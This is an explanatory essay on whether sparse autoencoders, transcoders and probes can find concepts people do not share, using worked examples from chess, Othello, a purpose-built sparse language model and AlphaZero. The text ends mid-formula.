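# Whether feature-based interpretability methods work for concepts humans do not share

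## Features, sparse dictionaries and the places where human concepts enter

Feature-based interpretability methods are used to find out what goes on inside a trained neural network. A researcher records the network's internal activity on many inputs, fits a second model that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, and then tries to describe in words what each pattern stands for. Most of this work is on language models, which learn from text that people wrote. When a pattern responds to Arabic script or to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, a person can easily recognise what it stands for.

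Researchers now apply the same tools to networks that play chess, process protein sequences or model gene activity in cells. Some patterns in those networks may match nothing that people have ever noticed, in which case nobody can check the result by recognising it. Researchers still have to settle whether the methods find anything real in such cases, and whether a network has one correct set of patterns or many equally good ones.

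### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the numbers at a given layer are the network's activations there. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies a small language model trained on chess games, in which this list has 512 entries. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions in activation space.

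A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated properties of the input. One reason is that properties can lie along directions that don't line up with the neuron axes. For example, if two properties lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both properties, although no information is lost. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than neurons.

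The assumption behind this search is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the activation h on an input x is roughly a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + ρ₃(x)w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ(x) is the strength of one property in the input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a knight on f3". Under the hypothesis, each feature also has its own direction.

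*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version looks false. The survey lists language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, others in which numbers lie on a spiral, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version survives, but partly because no counterexample could refute a claim about only some features. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data in every claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

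That may be good enough for concepts people share, but the exceptions could be a bigger problem with unfamiliar ones. A researcher who finds the weekdays arranged in a circle understands the shape because she already knows that the week repeats. But in a cell model, researchers may not know what shape to expect.

The methods also rest on the idea of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks, where training arranged the feature directions into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The paper cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

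A small case shows how it works. Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to represent three colours, an illustration that also appears in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a suitable arrangement, with three directions of length 1 at 120° to one another:

- red: w₁ = (1, 0)
- green: w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
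- blue: w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input with red at strength 2 and nothing else gives the activation (2, 0). We can read a colour back by multiplying the activation entry by entry with that colour's direction and adding the products, which gives 2 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue. The two negative numbers are interference, which occurs because the three directions share two dimensions. A ReLU, the standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the interference and leaves red at exactly 2. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features, provided only one is active at a time.

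The arrangement fails when the colours occur together. Equal amounts of all three (white) add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation for no colour (black), so no decoder can tell the two apart. Red and green at strength 1 each give (0.5, 0.87), and the readout returns the right two colours at half their strength. But this point lies exactly opposite blue, so one could also call that direction "yellow" and describe the activation as a single feature at strength 1. The activation alone does not determine which description to use.

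How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues place two features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout explains nearly all of it once they are rare enough. Researchers train *probes*, which are simple classifiers, on activations to predict a property they have already labelled. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a property that the network represents.

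### From activations to a dictionary

In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) estimates them. It is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active units out of a large stock. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write out the common TopK form, which in slightly different letters reads:

- encoder: z = ReLU(TopK(E(h − a) + b))
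- decoder: ĥ = Dz + c
- reconstruction loss: ‖h − ĥ‖²

The matrix E turns the activation h into a list of scores, usually many more than h has entries. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is z, and its entries are called *latents*. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own column of D, which is a direction in activation space, and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation ĥ. The columns of D together form the *dictionary*. Training needs no labels. It adjusts E, D and the offsets a, b and c until the squared distance between h and ĥ is small on average over a large set of recorded activations. An older design replaces TopK with a penalty in the loss on the total size of z.

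The colours show why a latent need not be a feature. Set K to 1 and give the dictionary three latents, for red, green and blue. On the mixture (0.5, 0.87) it can keep only one of them, say red at 0.5, and the squared error is 0.75. If a yellow latent replaces one of the three, or is added as a fourth, the error falls to zero. Training will favour a yellow latent if the mixture is common in the data. With K at 2, the dictionary could represent the mixture as the sum of red and green instead. The researcher chooses both K and the number of latents. Shi and colleagues report that the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

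A *transcoder* has nearly the same parts and a different target. Write g for the computation of one sublayer of the network, typically the feed-forward block of a transformer. The SAE reads h and rebuilds h. The transcoder reads h and predicts what the sublayer will put out:

TC(h) = D ReLU(Eh + b) + c ≈ g(h)

The rows of E now read from the sublayer's input and the columns of D write to its output, so researchers can follow a computation from latent to latent. The sublayers of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later sublayers read. If latent i in an early layer has value zᵢ and output direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer reads along eⱼ, then i directly contributes zᵢ × ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩ to the score of j. The angle brackets denote the multiply-and-add from the colour example. The value zᵢ changes with the input, but ⟨dᵢ, eⱼ⟩ depends only on the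 weights, so it can be computed once. With an ordinary SAE, the path runs through the sublayer's own nonlinearity, and both factors depend on the input.

Graphs of such links, with their causal effects on a particular output, are called *circuits*. Shi and colleagues note three limits of the formula. It describes the transcoder, so it holds for the original network only to the extent that TC(h) matches g(h). It applies to a latent j that is already active, so it does not show that i activated j. It also treats attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input, as fixed.

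### Where people come in

None of these equations contains a human concept. People introduce their concepts before and after training, starting with the choice of data. Karvonen and colleagues studied an Othello model that learned from randomly generated legal games and a chess model that learned from 16 million games between people on Lichess, so they looked for strategic properties, such as a pinned piece, only in the chess model. The dictionary's training data also matter. Shi and colleagues describe a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which dictionaries trained on sentences from one narrow task came close to a reference dictionary that researchers had built by hand for that task. Dictionaries trained on general text did worse on every measure, though they had also received less tuning.

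After training, a latent is identified only by a number. To name it, Peng and colleagues explain, researchers usually collect inputs that activate it most strongly and inputs that activate it weakly, then ask a language model what the strong ones have in common. The language model then uses the proposed description to label further inputs, and the description is scored by how well those labels match the latent's actual values. The description is limited to the vocabulary of whoever writes it, and annotators also find convincing patterns in the strongest examples for randomly chosen directions.

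Many studies outside language instead compare the latents with *annotations*, which are labels drawn from existing human knowledge. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues specified 768 properties of the form "this piece stands on this square" (12 kinds of piece, 64 squares) and added a list of strategic properties selected from domain knowledge and earlier work. A latent that tracks a real property missing from these lists does not raise the resulting scores, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that the scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

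The choice of categories can greatly affect how well a probe works. Lee and colleagues recount how Nanda and co-workers trained linear probes on a model of Othello. Probes for black and white discs were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my" and "your" discs reached 99%. The model had encoded the discs linearly as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white. This was an easy case because "mine" is an ordinary word and somebody thought of trying it.

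Finally, human concepts enter when researchers choose which latents to report. Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their latents reflect uninteresting surface properties of the input, such as the presence of a certain token, and they illustrate the ones that do not. According to Shi and colleagues, the examples in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the best-known demonstration on a large commercial model, were selected successes with hand-tuned interventions. Selecting examples is a reasonable way to show that interpretable latents exist, but a poor way to learn how many latents are not interpretable. A researcher who reports only the latents that make sense to her leaves out any non-human concepts along with the noise.

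### Three meanings of "non-human concept"

A network that learned without human data does not necessarily have non-human concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess purely by playing against itself, and found that simple models could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Researchers therefore have to establish case by case whether a network has non-human concepts, and it helps to know which of three different things they are looking for.

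In the mildest sense, a concept humans do not share is one that has no name but consists of familiar parts. A chess latent might respond to a certain pawn structure only when the queens are off and one king is exposed. There is no word for that, but any strong player could follow the description. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for this and other kinds of machine concepts. They demonstrate one new word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied, but people already have both of these concepts.

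A concept may also be new but learnable, so that a person has to acquire a new distinction rather than assemble it from ones they already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for what they call M minus H, the machine knowledge that humans lack. Four grandmasters did better on test positions after studying examples, and the researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn. Even here, the boundary with the milder sense is blurry, because M minus H includes both new concepts and new connections between old ones. Schut and colleagues also remark that what they found often combines known chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

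Finally, there may be concepts that people cannot learn, because they involve too many conditions at once or a kind of regularity that human memory and perception cannot handle. This is much harder to show, because when a grandmaster fails to learn a concept, the examples may have been bad, the training too short, or the vector an artefact of the method. Schut and colleagues' search is also not designed to find such concepts, since it keeps only those that another AI system could learn from examples and use.

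Peng and colleagues use "unknown concept" in yet another sense, to mean a concept that the researcher could not have said beforehand would answer her question. For instance, she might not have known that "surprise" predicts clicks on a headline, but she may easily understand this once she sees it. Finding such a concept is useful, but it is no evidence about non-human concepts in any of the three senses.

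### Four tests

Whether the methods "hold up" is really four questions, and a method can pass on one and fail on another.

1. **Recovering known properties.** Researchers take properties that they can already label, such as pieces on squares or binding sites in proteins, and check whether latents match them. A miss is ambiguous, because the network may not represent the property in the first place; a probe on the raw activations helps to tell. This is also the test on which dictionaries have the least to offer. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison over 113 labelled text tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations.

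2. **Finding unknown properties that someone can check.** A probe needs a label to start from. A dictionary does not, and Peng and colleagues argue that this is its real advantage. The check has to come from outside the dictionary: a chess engine's verdict on a position, say, or a laboratory measurement. A description that merely sounds plausible does not count.

3. **Tracking what the network causally uses.** Lee and colleagues insist on the difference between forming a representation and using it. Even networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable, so the fact that a property can be read off proves little about what the network does with it. The direct test is to intervene. *Ablation* removes a latent's contribution, *steering* adds to it, and the researcher looks at what happens to the output.

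4. **Giving the same answer twice.** One trains the dictionary again, from another random start or with a different number of latents, and compares the results. If one run returns red and green and the next returns yellow, both may rebuild the activations well, and neither has a clear title to be the network's own set of parts. A *canonical feature basis* would be a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. Theorems on *identifiability* state conditions under which the data allow only one dictionary.

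Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels. The lowest is "the property is encoded here", and the highest is an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Recovering known properties supports claims near the bottom of the scale, and interventions support claims near the top. Repetition supports a claim in between, that the directions themselves have been identified, but cannot establish it because two runs can share the same mistake. Discovery has no level of its own, because whether a property counts as unknown depends on what people know and not on the network. Recovering known properties is by definition impossible for a concept nobody can name, so the evidence has to come from interventions, repetition and discovery.

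## Testing dictionaries where the right answers are known

It makes sense to test a dictionary on concepts anyone can check before trusting it with concepts that have no name. If it misses a knight on f3 in a chess network that tracks the pieces, there is little reason to expect it to do better on unfamiliar concepts. Board games suit this test because a short program can work out from the moves whether a knight is on f3 or the king is in check.

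### Boards the networks never see

Karvonen and colleagues tested two networks of the same design, each with eight transformer layers, that had learned to predict how a written game record continues. One learned from chess records, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the other from Othello records, which list the squares where the players put their discs. Neither kind of record shows the board, but the chess network still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. That would be very hard without some internal representation of where the pieces are.

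*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites more direct evidence from experiments in which researchers edited the board encoded in an Othello network's activations and the network's predicted moves changed too. It also cites a warning from Vafa and co-workers, who studied an Othello network trained on championship games rather than random ones. When two openings led to the same board, the network could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. So researchers know the right answers for the board but only assume that they also hold for the network.

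### Black and white, mine and yours

In Othello, one player has black discs and the other white. When a player traps a line of opposing discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. Li and co-workers, the first researchers to look inside an Othello network, labelled the discs by colour, as people do. They recovered the board state from the network with a nonlinear probe, and the network seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and co-workers then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead, and a linear probe could recover the board.

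A small calculation shows how the wrong labels can hide a linear feature. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × s = +1, which gives four cases:

- m = +1, s = +1: black
- m = −1, s = −1: black
- m = +1, s = −1: white
- m = −1, s = +1: white

If we plot m against s, the two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square and so do the two white ones, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe can only add up multiples of m and s, so it gets at most three of the four cases right. The network could therefore represent both m and s linearly while a linear probe for "black" still failed.

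SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers cannot bias them by choosing the wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that the latents in their SAEs typically track properties relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". One latent responded to a knight on e2 or e7, a seemingly arbitrary pair of squares. They suggest that it detects an opposing knight one step in front of the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when black is to move and e7 when white is.

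But scoring the dictionary still requires labels. A latent for "my knight" would get a mediocre score against a label for "white knight", although nothing is wrong with it. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activations only at positions where white was about to move, so that "mine" and "white" meant the same thing. They could do this because they already knew about the relative frame. With a less familiar frame, a researcher might conclude that the dictionary had failed.

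### Two ways to score a dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues treat each board property as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to a position. They used 768 piece-on-square properties in chess and 128 in Othello (two kinds of disc on 64 squares). For chess, they also used strategic properties, including check, forks, pins, castling rights and the squares that the opponent threatens.

To compare a latent with a property, they turn the latent into a yes-or-no detector. Latent i counts as "on" when its value exceeds a fraction t of the largest value it takes in the data. Precision P is the share of "on" positions in which the property holds. Recall R is the share of positions with the property in which the latent is on. The F1 score combines the two:

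F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It reaches 1 only if the latent is on in exactly the right positions. *Coverage* takes the best latent for each property and averages over the set of properties G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max over i and t of F1(latent i at threshold t, property g)

For example, if there are three properties and their best latents score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, coverage is 2.1/3 = 0.70.

This score assumes that each property should have its own latent, which may be wrong. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions, and the dictionary has four latents that each respond to this knight with a different pawn formation, each covering a separate 100 of those positions. Each latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is only 0.4, even though one of the four is active whenever the knight is on f3.

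*Board reconstruction* gives credit for latents like these. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues noted for each latent every property that held in at least 95% of the positions where the latent was on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a property whenever any latent noted for it was on. Write b(x) for the true set of pieces on their squares at position x and b̂(x) for the predicted set. With D as the set of test positions, the score is:

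reconstruction = (1/|D|) Σ_x max over t of F1(b̂(x), b(x))

The four knight latents would recover the knight perfectly here. The score leaves out empty squares and, in chess, pieces still on their starting squares, since anyone can guess most of an early position from the move number. A dictionary trained on the first layer, which holds very little board information, scores 0.01 with this exclusion and 0.52 without it.

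### What the dictionaries recovered

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game. The table shows the best score of each kind for piece and disc positions, along with the scores of the best dictionary for a copy of the network with random weights.

| Score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
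| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries clearly capture something the networks learned, and most of the board can be read from their latents. But they fall short of the probes, so they lose some of the board information that is linearly present in the activations. The gap between coverage and reconstruction is consistent with the knight example, since Karvonen and colleagues report many latents for combinations such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3".

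I would not lean on the exact figures, though.

A breakdown by property in the same paper gives only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction of the chess pieces, and the paper does not explain the difference. The Othello coverage may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the scoring code, point out that it divides by 192 properties although 64 of them, the empty squares, never count, so coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.67. If the 0.52 in the table comes from the same calculation, it corresponds to 0.78 on a scale that goes up to 1.

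The strategic properties give a more uneven picture:

| Chess property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

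En passant is a rare pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. The SAE has a good latent for it despite being trained without labels, which is probably the most impressive result in the table. The queen result looks just as good but means almost nothing, because a network with random weights does almost as well. Whether a queen is still on the board correlates with how long the game has lasted.

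The dictionary misses "can give check", even though the probe shows that the information is there. Its best latent scores 0.54, barely more than the one from the random network. A latent that is always on would score almost as well on a property that holds in 35% of positions, since a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.35 give a score of 0.52. The results for pins and forks are harder to interpret because the linear probe also does poorly on them, so the network may not represent them linearly, or at all.

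An earlier result on Othello was much more discouraging. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which an SAE found only 9 of 180 board features. Each feature was a combination of a square and a state (empty, own disc or enemy disc), and linear probes could identify all 180 accurately. A latent counted only if it identified one of these features by itself with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) All nine latents detected whether a square was empty, which does not require tracking flipped discs. Changes to the SAE and the choice of layer later raised the count to 33.

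That is still a small fraction, but it does not contradict the reconstruction score of 0.95, because the 2024 test required one latent per square state. Latents for combinations of discs fail that test even if they are informative. The SAE's design also affects the reconstruction score. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs with similar numbers of active latents, about 180 to 260 per position, and the reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

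A match with a known property can also mislead, even when the labels are exact, because the latent may track a different property that agrees with the first on nearly all the data. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that track stable discs, which the opponent can no longer flip. They found candidates in the middle layers, but the results varied between training runs, and they concede that "stability" may be a mixture of simpler features such as corner and edge patterns. A disc in a corner is always stable, so a latent for "this corner is occupied" would match "this corner is stable" perfectly.

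### Changing the sparsity penalty

Karvonen and colleagues also used the boards to test a new way of training SAEs. Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the sum of the latents' values, which has the side effect of making the values too small. *p-annealing* replaces the sum with

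λ Σᵢ zᵢᵖ

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and p falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. To see the effect, compare one latent at 4 with four latents at 1. With p = 1, both cost 4. With p = 0.2, the single latent costs about 1.3 and the four still cost 4, so training has a reason to prefer the single latent. Starting with a low p tends to trap training in poor solutions, which is why p begins at 1.

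SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those with the constant penalty. They did about as well as Gated SAEs, which separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their values and need 50% more computation per pass.

The comparison also showed that the usual measures of SAE quality can miss differences between dictionaries. These measures are the number of active latents and how well the network still predicts when the SAE's output replaces its activations. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on these measures. The larger ones had better board scores, but a researcher could not have seen this difference in a network without such labels.

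### A language model with known parts

All the board scores depend on a list of properties that people drew up. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, took a different approach and built a small language model in such a way that they know its working parts. It has five layers, activations of 256 numbers, and a training set of short children's stories. The unusual part is the feed-forward block, which has 8,192 neurons per layer but lets only the eight most active ones through:

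MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Row i of V_in is the input pattern neuron i responds to. Column i of V_out, written vᵢ, is the direction the neuron adds to the output. Every output is therefore a sum of at most eight directions from a known list, which is the structure an SAE assumes.

The neurons are also fairly easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of them from the examples that activated them most strongly, then use each description to sort new examples into active and silent. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Guessing would give 50%. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of neurons also account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give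 "eat" at least 95% of its original probability.

For the test itself, they trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. The SAE rebuilt the block's output from that output, and the transcoder predicted it from the block's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the real block. The score is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one:

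recovery = (1/N) Σᵢ max over j of cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

Here N is the number of neurons and dⱼ is the output direction of latent j. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465.

These scores average each neuron's cosine similarity to its closest latent, so they don't measure the share of features found. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, and 0.465 to about 62°. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because there are so many chances of a near match. The average also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. A dictionary that recovered half the neurons exactly and the rest no better than chance would score 0.62. Several neurons can also share the same closest latent.

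The SAE's result is more worrying because the conditions were so favorable. The data had the assumed structure, the number of latents was right, and the true directions were among the solutions it could have learned. Its reconstruction error was only about 4%, so an SAE can reconstruct activations quite accurately from directions that are mostly not the ones the network uses. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. The result does not show that several dictionaries are equally correct, because the error was not zero and training may have stopped at a poor solution.

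Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's lead to its harder task. An SAE can use any directions that rebuild the output well, while a transcoder must also determine from the input when each direction applies. The transcoder might instead lead because it has the same form as the block it imitates. When they varied the number of active latents and the sparsity rule, the transcoder's score stayed at least 1.5 times the SAE's. With four active latents, for example, it was 0.661 against 0.378. This answers part of the objection, but all these transcoders still read linearly from the input, select a few units and write linearly to the output, as the real block does, so their lead may be smaller on networks built differently.

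In a second experiment, they trained an ordinary dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons. One combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The superposition account predicts this mixing when a network has to fit many features into fewer neurons, and here the features came from training on text rather than from the experimenters. An obvious next step would be to train a dictionary on the dense copy and check whether it recovers the original neurons, which would be a test closer to real networks.

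### Properties that nobody listed

The Sparse Transformer score compares directions with other directions, so nobody has to name what they represent. A neuron that nobody could describe would count as much as the one for loud noises. The board scores only measure how well latents match properties that people have already named. If a chess dictionary had 8,192 latents, including a perfect one for each of the 768 piece-on-square properties, coverage would be 1.0 whether the other 7,424 were noise or represented the most interesting chess concepts in the network.

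Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reversed the test by starting from the latents. Zhang trained transcoders and SAEs on a network that plays Othello on a 6×6 board, then fitted a decision tree to each latent, using yes-or-no facts about the game. The trees reproduced 58.1% of the transcoder latents almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. For the SAE latents, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. More flexible classifiers did not solve the problem, and Zhang concludes that the list of game facts was inadequate for 13 to 20% of latents.

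Zhang also argues that the unexplained latents must reflect the network's own representations, because the network predicts legal moves almost as well with the dictionaries in place. The Sparse Transformer result makes that doubtful, since reconstruction was good there even though most of the directions were wrong. The unexplained latents may represent board patterns that Zhang did not think to list, or they may represent nothing the network uses. Scores based on Zhang's list cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities.

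## Finding chess concepts that strong players lacked

An unexplained latent in an Othello network may be a discovery or noise, and one way to find out is to see whether anyone can learn something from it. Chess suits this test because engines have played better than any person for decades, people have written about chess strategy for centuries, and a grandmaster can try out a new idea on a fresh position.

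AlphaZero is a good network to start with because it learned only from its own games. Most other networks with recognisable concepts had learned from human text, images or labels, so their concepts were likely to be familiar to people.

### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues wanted to know how many familiar concepts AlphaZero's network had developed. They studied the network without the search AlphaZero normally runs on top of it. The network passes a position through 20 blocks of layers, then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result.

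They wrote each human concept as a function c that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts were yes-or-no, such as "the player to move has both bishops". Others were scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, for things like king safety. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the activations z after a given block:

minimise over w: average of (w·z − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, so it favours probes that use only a few entries of z. Probes for yes-or-no concepts used the same weighted sum, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for every block and for many checkpoints from the network's training. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games and tested it on 30,000.

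McGrath and colleagues also ran the probes on the raw input and on the network before training. Many concepts scored low in both cases, so the later scores reflect something the network learned. From about 32,000 of the million training steps onward, accuracy rose quickly with depth and levelled off at around the tenth block. When they predicted the network's evaluation from piece counts alone, the weights for knights, rooks and other pieces approached the textbook values after 128,000 steps.

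The match was not perfect, and some concepts became harder to predict from the network's activations as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict during training, then harder again. Its score for piece imbalance could be predicted from early blocks but not from the last one, and had almost no weight in the network's evaluation. The network may have dropped information it didn't need.

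The probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors in 12 positions, where it was far too favourable to White. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's search follows an exchange to its end before scoring the position, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead slightly, which Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to do. If so, Stockfish's score was the wrong label for what the network computes, much as "black" was the wrong label for an Othello disc.

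Four training runs also produced different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Two gave Black's 3…Nf6 a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and rated 3…a6 more likely. Yet human concepts developed in much the same way in the two runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, so networks can apparently share many concepts and still choose different moves.

McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations Z, with one row per recorded activation, as the product of two smaller tables:

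Z ≈ AF, with no negative entries in A or F

The rows of F are recurring patterns, and A gives the amount of each pattern in each activation. This resembles an SAE's dictionary, although the formula doesn't limit how many patterns can be active at once. Some patterns were interpretable, but most in the later layers remained unexplained. Probe accuracy had already levelled off by the middle of the network, so McGrath and colleagues concluded that the concepts they tested mainly covered the earlier layers. The later layers might choose between moves or compute properties missing from the list.

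### Turning a choice between moves into a direction

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's decisions instead (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, the journal version of their 2023 preprint). Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues assume that the preference has a reason, which corresponds to a direction in activation space.

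To find this direction, they compare the activations along the two lines. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. They look for the vector v that solves:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The concept should therefore be more strongly present in the preferred line at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries favours a vector with few nonzero entries. The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

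For example, suppose a layer has three entries, and their values in the preferred line exceed those in the worse line by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, 0, 1) after two. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so we require a margin of 1. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is then v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the entry that is higher in the preferred line after both moves.

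Schut and colleagues add further inequalities from worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line, but there are still few inequalities compared with the size of the layer. If the preferred line had 20 moves and worse lines branched off at 15 points, there would be about 300 inequalities for a vector with 16,384 entries. With so few constraints, some vector will nearly always fit, even if no single reason explains the preference. Finding a vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and most of the evidence has to come from later tests.

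They also chose positions where a new concept seemed likely. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61% in a match against the weaker one, so the disagreements involve knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training.

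To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared how many independent directions the activations occupy (their *rank*) on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmaster games. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, it was 6,771 and 6,544. They searched these two layers, treating rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look, but the proxy is very rough because a direction can add to the rank without corresponding to any concept.

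### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The *teachability* filter checks whether a second network can learn the concept from examples. For each vector, Schut and colleagues first collected "prototypes", positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of cases. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others.

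A weaker player may improve after studying any positions with a stronger player's answers, so the researchers also trained some students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes did better than these students on new prototypes, but also on random positions. This suggests that the prototypes were partly just more instructive in general, apart from anything they taught about a specific concept.

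The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. The paper gives this figure alongside the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many vectors were removed because the student could not learn from them and how many because there was no suitable student.

The *novelty* filter compares each remaining vector with AlphaZero's activations on the two sets of games. Let h₁, h₂, … be the main directions in the activations on human games, and a₁, a₂, … those on AlphaZero's games. The score is the difference between two reconstruction errors, each using k directions:

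novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

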